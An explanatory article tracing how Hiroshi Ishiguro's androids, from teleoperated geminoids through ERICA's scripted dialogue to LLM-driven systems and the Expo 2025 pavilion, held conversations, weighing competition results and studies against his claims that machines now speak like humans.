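# Hiroshi Ishiguro on large language models and conversational androids

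## How Ishiguro's androids held conversations before 2023

Hiroshi Ishiguro is a Japanese roboticist who builds androids, robots made to look and move like people, including several copies of himself. He received his doctorate in engineering from Osaka University in 1991 and has been a professor in its Department of Systems Innovation since 2009, according to the biography on the Nobel Prize's *2025 Tokyo* page. Since 2002 he has also worked at the Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute (ATR) near Kyoto, where he now directs the laboratories named after him.

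Ishiguro builds androids to find out what a human being is. In *Building artificial humans to understand humans* (2007), Ishiguro and Nishio started from the fact that a person talking with an android cannot see the mechanism inside it and may take it for a human. In the method they called android science, researchers can change the android's looks or behaviour and watch when people stop reacting to it as they would to a person. Ishiguro still gave much the same reason for making robots in a 2022 interview, *The Blurring of the Boundaries between Humans and Robots*. He said that nobody has a clear definition of a human being, intelligence or emotion, and that making robots is a way to work towards one.

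People who meet a humanlike robot expect humanlike conversation, which the AI of 2007 could not provide. Ishiguro and Nishio called this "the bottleneck" and said the final goal of their robotics was a machine that could converse like a human. In the meantime, a person could speak through an android from a distance, or the android could use a dialogue system, which is software that takes in what someone says and produces a reply.

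### A person behind the android

Geminoid HI-1, which Ishiguro's team at ATR completed in July 2006, took the first way. A geminoid is an android copy of a particular living person, and HI-1 copies Ishiguro. Nishio, Ishiguro and Hagita, in *Geminoid* (2007), describe a seated figure with silicone skin cast from his body and 50 air-driven actuators, 13 of them in the face. (A later copy, Geminoid HI-6, has 53 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, by Osaka University's count.)

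The operator sat in front of two monitors that showed the robot and its surroundings, and talked into a microphone. An infrared system tracked the corners of the operator's lips, and software turned their positions into commands for the robot's mouth. The operator could make the robot nod or stare with one mouse click. A server added breathing and blinking automatically, and delayed the operator's voice slightly to match the slower, air-driven lips.

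This worked well, at least as a way of being present. Ishiguro reported that he and his visitors got used to talking through HI-1 in less than five minutes, and that he felt poked when a visitor poked the robot's face, though the system gave him no sense of touch. Those are one operator's impressions of his own double, but Sakamoto, Kanda and colleagues also found in an experiment that people felt the operator's presence more strongly through HI-1 than on a video screen (*Android as a telecommunication medium with a human-like presence*, 2007). Because a human supplied every word, none of this shows whether a machine could hold a conversation.

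### One exchange with ERICA

Ishiguro and ATR created the android ERICA specifically for natural conversation, according to Kyoto University's *Talking to an android* (2019). ERICA looks like a young woman but is not modeled on a real person. Speech researchers at Kyoto University built much of its conversation software as part of a national research project that Ishiguro led.

*Talking with ERICA, an autonomous android* (Inoue, Milhorat and colleagues, 2016) describes how the android processes a visitor's question, such as "What is your hobby?" Sixteen microphones near ERICA pick up the voice and determine its direction, while a depth camera tracks where the visitor stands and which way their head is turned. The system accepts the words only if the visitor is in front of ERICA, is looking at its face, and is where the sound comes from. Without that check, ERICA would answer two people who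 were merely talking about it. Speech recognition then turns the sound into text.

The program then chooses a reply by comparing the text with a list of 31 prepared topics, first by keywords and then by a numerical measure of how similar the wording is. Here "hobby" matches, so ERICA gives the stored answer of movies, sports and cartoons. If the visitor then pauses, the program adds a stored follow-up question, such as whether the visitor has the same hobbies.

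A speech synthesiser assembled the answer from recorded fragments of speech. Other software derived lip and head movements from the rhythm and pitch of that audio, so that the face and voice stayed in sync. A later version also automated blinking and glances away from the speaker.

Most of this chain can handle unexpected sentences. The recogniser will try to transcribe anything, and the synthesiser can pronounce any text it receives. But the list of 31 topics covers only some of what visitors might say. When a visitor said something that matched none of them, the program looked for a "focus word", a new piece of information in the sentence, and built a stock response around it. This could seem like listening for a while. For example, when a visitor mentioned eating a hot dog yesterday, the program replied "Hot dog?" and then asked where the shop was.

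### Why the reply was the weak step

The Kyoto group measured how well stock responses could sustain a conversation. In *An Attentive Listening System with Android ERICA*, Inoue, Lala and colleagues (2020) wrote that an android able to converse freely on any topic was "still a long way off", so they gave ERICA the easier job of listening. Twenty people aged 70 to 90 talked to it about a memorable trip or a good meal. The program could repeat the latest noun or adjective ("A museum"), add a question word to it ("Which museum?"), react to a word its dictionary listed as happy or sad, or fall back on "I see". It ranked these responses in a fixed order and used the highest one it could produce from what the person had said.

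Each conversation ended after seven minutes because trials had shown that the system became too repetitive after that. Two evaluators judged 58.2% of the responses they checked to be appropriate for a listener, excluding responses of the "I see" type and murmurs of attention. Part of the problem was speech recognition, which had a word error rate of 33.8% for these elderly speakers.

In the same experiment's second condition, a hidden human operator controlled ERICA using the same small set of responses as the program. Participants rated the program about as highly as the human at encouraging them to talk and seeming to listen actively, but they rated the human higher on understanding, interest and empathy. The choice of replies explains only part of this gap, because the operators also heard the speakers properly and used their own voices.

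Ishiguro's own group instead wrote more dialogue by hand. *A study of interactive robot architecture* (2022), by Minato, Sakai, Ishiguro and colleagues, describes 80 hand-written scripts for the android ERICA, covering 25 topics, all for a first meeting with a stranger in a lounge. Each script is a decision tree in which the android speaks, waits, and follows the branch that fits the answer. Between scripts, the software picks the next topic using running estimates of how the two are getting on. A compliment raises the partner's estimated liking for the robot by 0.05, and a contemptuous phrase lowers it by 0.2. As the estimates rise, the software can choose more private topics.

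They chose scripts because chatbots trained on huge collections of dialogue still became incoherent, by their account after 10 to 30 turns at best. The scripts kept a conversation coherent for about ten minutes. They concede in the paper that people have to write every branch of a script, that nobody can write enough branches for everyday talk, and that a programmer typed in the tastes ERICA professes.

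The group then ran a variant of the Turing test, which a machine passes if the person talking with it takes it for a human. They told 25 people that the android sometimes ran by itself and sometimes under remote control, though it always ran by itself, and asked afterwards which it had been. Twelve of the 25 felt to some degree that a person was controlling it. That is a respectable result for decision trees, but nobody in the study talked with a remote-controlled ERICA, so the answers partly reflect what people believed robots could do. Participants who recognised the program mostly noticed that it took its turn at the wrong moment or murmured agreement in the wrong place. Turn-taking, the timing by which speakers know when to talk, pause and listen, was a second weakness that better sentences would not fix.

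### The Dialogue Robot Competition of 2022

In August 2022, researchers from ATR's Hiroshi Ishiguro Laboratories and several universities ran a contest that came close to isolating the reply step. *Overview of Dialogue Robot Competition 2022* (Minato, Higashinaka and colleagues, 2022) explains that every team used the same robot, Android I. *Spoken Dialogue Strategy Focusing on Asymmetric Communication with Android Robots* (Kawakubo, Ishii and colleagues, 2022) describes the robot as based on ERICA. Android I has 18 degrees of freedom and arms that do not move. The organisers also supplied software for recognising faces and speech, producing the voice, and controlling gaze, lips, head and posture. The teams were left to handle dialogue management, which decides what the robot says and with what expression.

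The robot played a travel agent at a mock counter in Miraikan, a science museum in Tokyo. A visitor picked two of six sights and had about five minutes to choose one with the robot's help. The organisers had secretly assigned the robot one of the two to promote. Afterwards visitors rated the conversation on nine seven-point scales, and the organisers measured how far their preferences had shifted towards the promoted sight. 347 visitors took part, about 27 for each system.

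For comparison, the organisers entered a simple program of their own. It described the two sights, answered from a fixed set of facts, and otherwise replied "I don't know" or "I can't answer". Four of the twelve teams made a worse overall impression than this program. Many teams had the robot lead the conversation and ask closed questions, so that customers had little chance to stray from what the designers had prepared. Kawakubo and colleagues traced some of their robot's breakdowns to errors in the supplied speech recognition.

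### A language model inside a script

The team from LINE, a Japanese internet company, instead used a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. An LLM continues an opening passage, called a prompt, with words that are likely to follow. If the prompt describes a cheerful travel guide and contains a few sample exchanges with customers, the LLM will probably reply to a new customer's remark in the same manner. LINE's system therefore composed its answers instead of looking them up as ERICA's had, so it could reply to remarks nobody had foreseen. But a likely sentence may be false, or may contradict what the robot said a minute earlier.

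LINE's model was HyperCLOVA, a Japanese LLM with 82 billion parameters. *Tourist Guidance Robot Based on HyperCLOVA* (Yamazaki, Yoshikawa and colleagues, 2022) describes how the system restricted it. The conversation always went through the same stages: greeting, small talk, a short explanation, an interview, a recommendation, the customer's questions and a farewell. Fixed lines and simple rules moved the conversation from one stage to the next, and the model wrote particular lines in between. For example, the robot asked every customer, "What do you do for a living?", and HyperCLOVA wrote the follow-up to the answer. Some interview questions were fixed, and HyperCLOVA had written others, such as whether the customer liked detective dramas, in advance from a summary of each sight. During the interview, the model wrote only comments on the customer's answers. If a comment contained a question,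 the program discarded it and generated another. For questions about prices or opening hours, the system first searched a database and put the relevant facts into the prompt.

The team later explained its choice in *Building a hospitable and reliable dialogue system for android robots* (2023), saying that systems built for such tasks from LLMs alone often produce irrelevant, inconsistent or contradictory utterances. Under the scenario, neither the order of events nor the sight to promote depended on the model. The model could still invent things, and the team wanted it to do so in the closing pitch, where the robot described a visit to the sight in words that HyperCLOVA had made up from positive TripAdvisor reviews.

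LINE's LLM-based system came second in the public round and first in the final, which was judged by dialogue researchers and people from the tourist industry. Its robot scored highest for trustworthiness, at 5.19 out of 7, but each team had too few visitors for its lead over the next system, at 5.04, to mean much. Its lowest score was 4.23 for naturalness, which the team blamed on waits of two to four seconds before each response and out-of-place answers such as "I'm not sure. Please search by yourself." The team that won the public round scored 5.35 for naturalness with a system that adapted its questions to a personality guessed from the customer's face, so using an LLM was evidently not yet the most reliable way to please visitors.

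It also created a problem, because a script's author can mark where the robot should smile, but a sentence composed on the spot has no such marks. As a stopgap, LINE had the robot smile most of the time and widen its eyes whenever the text contained an exclamation mark. ERICA has since moved to the new method. In *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (2026), an LLM writes ERICA's questions, and a separate model predicts when the robot should take its turn.

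### The wish for 2030

Some time before this, Ishiguro completed a sentence about the AI application he would like to have by 2030 for a short Goethe-Institut profile, *Hiroshi Ishiguro*. He wanted an autonomous conversational robot, or a semi-autonomous avatar that "properly understands my intentions" and could go out to work for him during something like a pandemic. Ishiguro uses "avatar" to mean a robot or screen character through which a person acts at a distance.

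The profile is undated, but in its companion interview, the Goethe-Institut's *Reality is catching up to science fiction*, the interviewer remarks that five years have passed since Ishiguro introduced ERICA. The interview's introduction also says that ERICA's part in a film called *b* was announced "earlier this year", and the podcast Over Coffee spoke with the film-maker about that production in the summer of 2020. The wish therefore almost certainly dates from about 2020, some two years before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

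In the same interview, Ishiguro said that ERICA, with 150 topics and up to ten minutes of conversation, could speak to a stranger "better than most of us can". This claim goes far beyond what the experiments support. He evidently did not think the autonomous conversational robot was finished, since he was still wishing for one.

The semi-autonomous avatar was also government policy. Ishiguro's slides for Japan's Moonshot research programme, *誰もが自在に活躍できるアバター共生社会の実現* (roughly, "Realising an avatar-symbiotic society in which everyone can play an active part"), give the official target for 2030, which is for one person to run ten or more avatars on a single task as quickly and accurately as they could run one. One person can't hold ten conversations at once, so the avatars would have to do most of the talking themselves. The slides describe a schoolteacher in 2050 whose avatars handle about 80%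 of the conversation with pupils. She takes over when a problem is hard to explain.

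## Language models in the laboratory's androids and avatars, 2023 and 2024

In *AIと人間* ("AI and humans"), the abstract for a November 2024 lecture, Ishiguro wrote that robots and CG agents (computer-drawn characters that talk with people from a screen) have been able to speak like humans since the development of large language models. He expected both robots and agents to become even more humanlike, and wanted to discuss how people should deal with them.

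To "speak like humans" can mean producing sentences that a person might have said, or it can mean talking face to face as a person would, which includes hearing the other person correctly, answering in time and looking at them at the right moments. The evidence from 2023 and 2024 supports the claim much better in the first sense than in the second.

At a symposium at Nishogakusha University in Tokyo on 2 March 2024, Ishiguro showed a video of his geminoid talking with students. *「漱石アンドロイド」プロジェクト 2023年度 共同研究報告書* (2024), the university's report on its android of the novelist Natsume Sōseki, records that he said the geminoid's AI had taken in his past books, behaved just like him, and could keep up its side of the conversation. Ishiguro chose the video himself, so it doesn't show how often such conversations go wrong.

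According to the Michael Dukakis Institute, he spoke in Tokyo again on 28 March about how avatars can interact with AI. In August he gave a remote talk to Robophilosophy 2024, a conference on the philosophy of robots. His abstract for it, in Aarhus University's *AI Avatars and the Future Society*, is more cautious than the one from November. He credits AI with significant advances in avatar technology but makes no claim about speaking like a human. Raja Chatila, a roboticist at Sorbonne University, and Mihaela Constantinescu, a philosopher at the University of Bucharest, questioned him afterwards. Robophilosophy's *Talk by Hiroshi Ishiguro* names them but does not record what they asked.

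### Geminoid HI-6

Ishiguro gives Geminoid HI-6, the sixth android copy of himself, as an example of the change. He said in CNBC's *Father of humanoids* (2024) that its main feature is conversation, and that his team had connected it to an LLM and "input ten of my books and almost all media interviews".

For years Ishiguro had sent geminoids to give lectures when he was too busy. In an essay for the Nishogakusha University report, he recalls that organisers who could choose between him and the geminoid more often chose the geminoid. They could see it up close, and shipping it abroad cost far less than his flights and hotels. But he still had to answer the audience's questions himself by remote control. He told CNBC that HI-6 can now answer them. By early 2026 his latest geminoid was also teaching classes, according to Nautilus' *How Human Is Human?* (2026).

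The essay also explains what had delayed him. He had wanted a fully autonomous android since 2000, but the one he exhibited at the 2005 World Expo in Aichi could answer only a very narrow set of questions. To improve it, he needed a lot of recorded conversation, including gestures and eye movements, so he built the first geminoid to collect this by talking through it himself. Language models made up for the shortage of words because their makers trained them on existing text. Text contains little about when to nod or look away, so the models helped much less with gestures and eye movements.

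### One question from the audience

Engineers usually give an LLM somebody's books in one of three ways. They can paste the full text into the prompt, so the model has all of it for every answer. Ten books at roughly 100,000 characters each come to a million characters of Japanese, more than most models of 2024 could take in at once. With retrieval, software cuts the books into short passages, finds the few that best match a question, and puts only those into the prompt. Engineers can also train the model further on the books until it tends to continue a sentence as Ishiguro would. Further training can capture someone's manner, but it's less reliable for facts because the model then answers without a passage in the prompt.

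Ishiguro's word "input" could mean any of the three, and CNBC does not say which one HI-6 uses. Retrieval seems most likely given the amount of text, but this is a guess.

Suppose it does use retrieval, and someone in the audience asks why Ishiguro made a copy of himself. Speech recognition turns the question into text. The retrieval software scores the stored passages by how close they are in meaning to the question. It might pick one where Ishiguro says, as he does in the Nishogakusha essay, that a copy of himself is easy to judge because people can compare it directly with him. The prompt contains that passage, the question, and an instruction to answer as Ishiguro. The LLM writes a reply and a synthesiser speaks it.

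The android's face and body then have to match its speech. Ishiguro's geminoids already had software that works out lip, head and body movements, and even emotion, from an operator's voice alone. His laboratory at ATR has also built software for androids in general that generates these movements from speech audio and a few simple commands, such as an emotion or something to look at, which a person or another program still has to choose.

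The next person might ask about something Ishiguro has never written about. The software would still return its closest passages, however poor the match, and the LLM would probably still write a fluent answer in his style. The audience could not easily tell this answer from the earlier one. A simple check would be to ask Ishiguro and HI-6 the same questions separately and compare their answers, but neither CNBC nor Nishogakusha University describes such a check.

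### Travel plans for 419 customers

The Dialogue Robot Competition of 2023 was a harder test because members of the public were the judges. All twelve teams used an LLM, up from only one team the year before. Minato, Higashinaka and colleagues (2024) explain in *Overview of Dialogue Robot Competition 2023* that they recommended LLMs to the teams and made the task more difficult accordingly.

The android now had ten minutes to help a customer plan a day in Kyoto that included two sights. It had to find out what the customer wanted, suggest places and produce a workable plan, using pictures and maps on a monitor beside it. The organisers also moved the public round from a museum to two branches of the travel agency JTB, in Nagoya and Fukuoka, where 419 customers took part in October and November. Customers again rated the conversation on nine seven-point scales. They also said whether they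 had made a plan and whether they thought it was feasible.

For comparison, the organisers built a fairly simple system on GPT-4, OpenAI's LLM. After each remark from the customer, GPT-4 wrote a search query for a database of sights, such as temples in the Higashiyama district. It then chose up to three of the results and wrote the reply. The table gives the results Minato and colleagues report for this system, the four finalists and the team with the lowest ratings.

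| System | Customers | Average of nine ratings | Naturalness | Made a feasible plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIYAMA | 17 | 5.82 | 4.94 | 94% |
| ROS | 20 | 5.15 | 4.75 | 85% |
| JERRY_cis | 14 | 4.48 | 3.43 | 86% |
| SBIntuitions | 27 | 4.41 | 3.78 | 85% |
| Organisers' GPT-4 system | 200 | 4.30 | 3.59 | 77% |
| Lowest-rated team | 18 | 2.78 | 2.44 | 28% |

All of these systems used LLMs and ran on almost identical androids, yet their average ratings ranged from 2.78 to 5.82. Six of the twelve teams made a worse impression than the organisers' GPT-4 system. Small differences in the table mean little, since a single customer changes JERRY_cis's figure in the last column by seven percentage points, but the gap between the highest and lowest ratings is too large to be due to chance.

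Of the nine ratings, naturalness bears most directly on Ishiguro's claim. It was the lowest rating for nine of the thirteen systems, and only four systems averaged above 4, the middle of the scale. Customers evidently did not feel they were talking with something that spoke like a human.

The time an LLM takes to compose a sentence was part of the problem. The organisers write that efforts to shorten the wait, or to make it feel shorter, had a significant effect on the ratings. One team had its android say a filler before each LLM answer. Two others ran several models at the same time, so one could reply while another summarised the conversation or searched the database.

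The teams also did not rely on the models for everything. Several got routes between sights from a navigation service, and several kept a scenario of fixed stages, much as LINE had in 2022. Yamazaki and Yoshikawa, who had worked on LINE's robot, returned with the SBIntuitions team and prepared many day plans in advance, so the android only had to recommend a suitable one.

MIYAMA's android looked at customers through a camera and complimented them on their appearance. The organisers think this contributed greatly to its ratings, which were the highest on all nine scales. Every team had an LLM, so fluent text alone can't explain MIYAMA's lead.

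### Forty-two interviews with ERICA and TELECO

A later study at first seems to support Ishiguro better. Two robots interviewed 42 attendees at SIGDIAL 2024, an international conference on dialogue research, and 69% of those interviewed described the experience as positive. Pang, Fu and colleagues at Kyoto University conclude in *Human-Like Embodied AI Interviewer* (2024) that their system conducted interviews "just like a human". Ishiguro's avatar project supported the research, but he did not co-write the paper.

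However, the robots did not use an LLM to choose their words in these interviews. The system could use GPT-4o-mini to write follow-up questions, but the team left that out at the conference to keep the questions the same for everyone. Instead, the robot used keyword rules, asking a stock follow-up question if an answer was shorter than five words or lacked a word such as "because". People who agreed that conversational AI should be humanlike were asked whether it should have negative human traits too, and people who disagreed were asked about preventing misuse. When the software needed time, the robot said something like "That's interesting!" The team used LLMs only afterwards, to correct the transcripts, analyse the opinions, and write a presentation that a CG agent gave on the last day. As a conversation partner, this ERICA was closer to the listening system of 2020 than to HI-6.

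The study also had no comparison group. Some people talked with ERICA and others with TELECO, a less humanlike robot with a screen for a face, but the 69% figure combines the two. The robot itself asked people how they had felt about the interview, which lasted two or three minutes, and the researchers gathered further comments in conversation afterwards, without using a questionnaire. People often give polite answers when asked in person, and some may do the same with a robot.

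The sample was also small. Of the 42 people, 29 (69%) were positive, 11 neutral and 2 negative. The 95% confidence interval for the positive share is 54% to 81%, using Wilson's method, which works better for small samples. That interval assumes the 42 were a random sample of some larger group, but they were all people at one specialist conference.

Two participants found the fixed questions repetitive, and Pang and colleagues hope to fix this by having an LLM write more of them. Others thought the synthetic "mhmm" sounded wrong. Some found ERICA's likeness to a human unsettling, while others valued the feeling that someone was there with them, which was weaker with TELECO.

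### Knowing when to speak

Turn-taking remained a separate problem. A typical system treats a silence as the end of the person's turn and only then passes their words to the LLM. But people pause in the middle of sentences, so the system will interrupt them unless it waits longer, which makes it seem slow.

This was still a limitation of ordinary LLMs in 2025. Kennington, Lison and Schlangen (2025), in *Prior Lessons of Incremental Dialogue and Robot Action Management*, write that people expect a robot to take its turn without a gap and to nod or murmur while they talk, and that common LLMs handle neither. They also point out that a robot needs to be able to revise its decisions. If speech recognition first outputs "gray box" and then corrects this to "green box", the robot may already be moving toward the gray one and saying so. An LLM has no built-in way to withdraw input it has already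 processed.

One partial remedy is a separate model that predicts from the voice when the speaker is about to stop. The Kyoto group presented one for ERICA at SIGDIAL and kept this approach in its 2026 system. The prediction helps little if the LLM then takes a second or two to compose its answer, so the system also has to start preparing a reply while the person is still talking.

Researchers have also begun to build "full-duplex" models, which listen and speak at the same time. Ishiguro's report on his avatar project for the year to March 2025 describes J-Moshi, the first such model for Japanese. Higashinaka's group at Nagoya University adapted it from an English-language system, using recordings of Japanese conversation, where speakers often overlap. The group still planned to make J-Moshi's speech more coherent and had not yet applied the model to robots.

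The same report shows that speech can be lost before it reaches an LLM. In recordings from a public avatar event, Google's speech recognition failed to detect 1,582 of 4,449 stretches of speech, or 36%. The project's own detector detected speech in 97% of the missed cases, which at least lets a robot ask people to repeat themselves.

In 2020, people rated a hidden human operator above ERICA's own program for interest and empathy. The Kyoto group has since run a similar comparison, for conversations such as giving advice. According to Ishiguro's report, which does not give the scores, the group's newer system came close to the human operator on both measures.

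### One operator, several avatars

Avatars don't have to meet the same standard, because a person can take over when the software fails. LLMs generate most of the avatar's speech and give the operator a summary of what has happened so far.

Ishiguro's project tried this at NIFREL, a combined aquarium and zoo in Osaka. One operator looked after six stationary robots that talked with visitors. Software watched for conversations that were breaking down, alerted the operator and gave the reason. In a version with two operators, an LLM also summarised each conversation at the handover, and the operators found the summaries more useful than the raw transcripts. In a separate test, online workers read summaries less than 30% as long as the original conversations, then wrote the next reply. Their replies were about as good as those written from the full text.

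For 28 days in November and December 2024, a moving robot at NIFREL also talked about the animals. Its prompt contained facts about them and whatever the visitor seemed to be looking at. In 50 of 65 conversations, visitors rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7. The operator was supposed to step in only when necessary, and supplied less than 30% of what the robot said.

Ishiguro's report concludes from this that the cost of controlling the moving robot fell by more than 70%, and that one operator for six robots costs a sixth as much as six operators. These savings are calculated rather than measured, on the assumption that every robot would otherwise need its own full-time operator, and they leave out the cost of engineers and software. Still, the report shows one person covering six conversations in a public place, a good part of the way to the government's target of ten avatars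 per person by 2030.

Ishiguro also sells this kind of service. He is president and chief executive of Avita, a start-up from Osaka University with about 140 staff, which has raised 1.89 billion yen, according to a presentation by AVITA (2026) to a Japanese government committee. Its main product for customer service, AVACOM, puts CG avatars on screens in places such as shops, stations and tourist offices. Fisher (2024), in *Japanese Bank SMBC Trialing Customer Service Digital Avatars in Contact Centers*, reports that one of Japan's largest banks was trying AVACOM in a corporate call centre. When a writer for Nautilus visited Ishiguro's Tokyo office in early 2026, a smiling avatar at the front desk asked for the visitor's details, but the writer went to find a human instead.

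Ishiguro therefore has a commercial interest in people believing that machines now speak like humans, which is a reason to rely more on the measurements than on his general statements. Avita built its own product on a more modest assumption about AI than the one in his November abstract. The AI answers first and handles simple questions, and a remote operator is brought in when a conversation needs human judgement or tact.

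## Talking androids at Expo 2025 and in public since

Expo 2025, the world's fair in Osaka, ran from 13 April to 13 October 2025. Ishiguro produced one of its pavilions, Future of Life, a black building with water running down the outside. The pavilion held around thirty avatars and robots, according to Uchiyama's *Future of Life*. Zone 1 covered the history of objects that Japanese people have treated as living, and zone 2 showed daily life 50 years in the future. In zone 3, visitors met human beings as they might be in 1,000 years.

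Ishiguro summed up the pavilion's argument as "humans will become robots" in an interview with MoN Takanawa (2026), the Tokyo museum that later restaged the pavilion. He thinks a body made of protein can last about 150 years at most, which is too short for a species that wants to live in space. People already hand over many of their abilities to technology, and he hypothesizes that they will eventually replace their bodies too.

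Eight members of Nishogakusha University's Soseki android club visited in September 2025. Their detailed reports of what the public saw appear in the university's *2025年度 漱石アンドロイド研究会 活動報告書及び台本集* (2026; roughly, "Activity report and collected scripts of the Soseki android club"). A film in Zone 2 told a story about a girl called Kana and her grandmother in 2075. One android watched the screen with the visitors and smiled at it, and another sat among them in a mock-up of a train.

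The grandmother learns that she does not have long to live. A counsellor offers her a choice between a natural death and living on as an android with her memories. She asks whether this would be like leaving her love behind in the world, and the counsellor says it would be very close. The film ends as Kana answers the doorbell, so visitors never find out what her grandmother chose. The students disagreed about it afterwards. Ishiguro told MoN Takanawa that the important point was that Kana wants her grandmother to become an android and her grandmother doesn't ask for it.

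### Where the androids got their words

Most of the talking at the pavilion did not involve visitors. The grandmother's story was a film, so its lines were fixed. In the next room androids played the piano, presented a television show and chatted with one another, and one talked about having climbed Everest. All of this could have been scripted, but neither Ishiguro nor the students say how the team produced the lines. Ishiguro's laboratory at ATR says it generated the movements of many of the androids with its existing motion software, which needs speech audio as input and doesn't write the speech.

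The three androids in zone 3, called Momo, did not speak. The pavilion's website promised that they would communicate with visitors, but one student, Noguchi, wrote that she never felt any communication and that people looked at the androids as if they were animals in a zoo. She may have missed their response to visitors' gaze. According to Happyell's *After the Expo*, a visitor's report on the Tokyo version, Momo can detect a person's gaze and move closer, a function the organisers kept quiet about during the Expo.

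Two furry, monkey-shaped robots called aiai did talk with visitors. RIKEN, a Japanese national research institute, developed them to recognise their surroundings and converse in a way that suited the situation. Its *GRP collaborates with the Signature Pavilion "Future of Life" at Expo 2025* (2025) announced that they would introduce the Expo and the pavilion through dialogue. ATR's *Fluffy and Stylish! Introducing aiai with Enhanced Charm* (2025) reports that, in practice, aiai welcomed people at the foot of an escalator and encouraged them to go up.

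RIKEN's description suggests that the robots ran by themselves, while ATR calls aiai a "cybernetic avatar", a term Ishiguro's project also uses for robots with a human operator. Neither organisation says whether an LLM, a script or a person supplied the words, though a few stored sentences would have been enough to direct people upstairs.

People elsewhere in the world could see the pavilion through a robot that moved around inside it. ATR advertised eight tours in English in *Take part in the Expo from all over the world!*, and Ishiguro's team offered seven more in Japanese. Each tour had a guide called Petra and was open to up to 1,000 accounts. A thousand people can't steer one robot at once, so most presumably just watched. ATR doesn't say whether they could speak to anyone at the pavilion, or whether Petra's words came from a person, a script or an LLM.

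Ishiguro's pavilion also helped make an android of Ito Mancio for the Italian pavilion. According to Adnkronos' *Osaka Expo Attracts Visitors with Authentic, Hands-On Exhibits*, he was a member of a Japanese mission to the pope in the late 16th century. ANSA's *Expo* (2025) reports on a public debate about the android in September 2025. Soeda Ryusho, the chief priest of a temple on Mount Koya, said that people might one day mourn the dead through an android, as they now do with a memorial tablet. Ishiguro said that the pavilion's most important role was to raise the question of how people will use robots and AI once everyone has access to them. Neither ANSA nor the General Commissioner's Office of Italy for Expo 2025 Osaka (2025), which issued its own release on the debate, says whether the android could hold a conversation.

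The Expo opened more than two years after the release of ChatGPT, yet none of these organisations names an LLM behind any of the exhibits. Visitors mostly saw androids moving convincingly to words that may well have been written in advance, though many probably left thinking they had seen conversational AI.

### Companions

Yuriko Ryan, a bioethicist and gerontologist in Vancouver, wrote about the pavilion in *Between Ishiguros*, an essay for the Hastings Center. The title refers to Hiroshi Ishiguro and the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro, whose *Klara and the Sun* is about an artificial friend. She reports that when someone asked Hiroshi Ishiguro what role his androids had, he answered "Companions." He also told a journalist interviewing him beside his android copy that the boundary between people and AI androids would vanish as people used them more. He added that this would cause problems unless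 people began to think deeply about what it means to be human.

Ryan accepts that androids can offer connection and companionship, but objects that they may also reduce encounters between people to "mere data exchanges and engineered simulations". She is particularly concerned about health care, where part of the healing has traditionally come from the relationship between a patient and the person treating them. Clinicians already have little time to build trust, and staff shortages could push hospitals to leave more of the talking to machines. She allows that androids might instead take over other work and give clinicians more time with patients. Her darker example is a humanoid that goes through someone's medical records and advises them to consent to die, which is fairly close to the counselling scene in zone 2.

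She cites Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, one of the first chatbots, in the 1960s and later warned against treating such programs as human. ELIZA mostly turned people's typed remarks back into questions, much as ERICA did with "Hot dog?" half a century later. Seki, one of the Nishogakusha students, had helped to run the university's Soseki android as a graduate assistant. Seki wrote that it had no memory, personality or AI and was therefore a precision machine, but writing this down still felt like speaking ill of someone. If a person who knows how the machine works can feel this way, an android that answers fluently will probably affect people more strongly.

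But becoming attached to a machine is different from losing human company, and Ryan cites no study in which attachment led to that loss. She also treats the pavilion as a display of generative AI combined with robotics, but doesn't name an exhibit that used generative AI.

Ishiguro made the opposite case to Ryan's when he spoke to Nautilus in early 2026, though he was not replying to Ryan. He said that many depressed people who cannot go out are very active on the internet, and that autistic children "cannot speak to humans but can speak to robots". In his view, people need more options, and technology provides them. The remark about autistic children is far too general, since many do speak to people, and he offered no figures. But his argument depends only on its being true of some. A robot doesn't take human conversation away from a child who talks to nobody, and someone who cannot leave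 home may use an avatar to meet other people.

Ishiguro has a good answer for the people he mentions, but not for Ryan's hospital, where a nurse would have come if the android had not been there. The grandmother's story raises another difficulty, because an extra option may not benefit an old woman if her granddaughter is the one who wants her to take it.

### What visitors thought

Ishiguro says the pavilion received high praise, but nobody appears to have published a survey of its visitors. The University of Osaka sent a party of 25, including its president, and quotes one of them as saying that the stories were "wistful yet moving" and made people reflect on human life. They were Ishiguro's colleagues, so their praise is weak evidence of what other visitors thought.

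An Aarhus University conference paper, *Speculative Experiments and Cybernetic Sociality* (2025), treats the pavilion as a kind of public experiment. The Expo's organisers called the whole site a "People's Living Lab", and on this reading Future of Life was a place where people could try out a possible future with androids in it. The paper connects the pavilion to the government-funded avatar project, whose stated aim is to free people from the limits of body, brain, space and time by 2050, and deliberately avoids dismissing this as a transhumanist dystopia. It was written in preparation for fieldwork and contains no observations of visitors. It also uses "experiment" more loosely than the studies of ERICA do, since the pavilion had no comparison group and nobody measured an outcome.

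The Nishogakusha students are the closest thing to a sample, and they were already fond of androids. Several still left the exhibition uneasy. Ikeda feared that people would value life less if it had no end. She also doubted whether someone who needed programming to keep up with a changing world would still be the same person. Hamada, by contrast, found the whole exhibition gentle and felt affection for even the most mechanical robots.

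### Kyoto and the Humanoids Summit

When the Expo closed, seven of the androids went to Kyoto Prefecture, which had won an open tender for them, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Expo Androids to Be Moved to Kyoto* (2025). The prefecture got them free of charge. The prefecture and Ishiguro's new Future of Life institute at ATR first showed some of them in Keihanna Science City on 21 and 22 February 2026. Members of the public watched a 35-minute film about the pavilion and then looked at the androids, but the programme didn't include talking with them.

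Ishiguro's own double, the Geminoid, answered questions in public that spring. At the Humanoids Summit in Tokyo on 28 May, an Associated Press journalist heard it answer one about the meaning of robots. In a slightly monotonous but humanlike voice, it said that robots would live alongside people and were "the mirror of human beings". Kageyama (2026), in *This professor asked his robot clone about the future*, judged this as good as, if not better than, the professor's own answer to a similar question. Ishiguro had said that people were interested only in his robot, not in him, and that he considered it a success if people identified with what he had made.

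Kageyama doesn't say how the android was controlled. An LLM is the most likely explanation, since Ishiguro's latest Geminoid uses one. Ishiguro had told Nautilus a few months earlier that this Geminoid was "more clever than me" and that students liked talking with it because it could answer any kind of question. But a question about the meaning of robots is very predictable, and an operator or a stored answer could have handled it equally well, so this exchange is weak evidence of what the android can do.

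### The two Soseki androids

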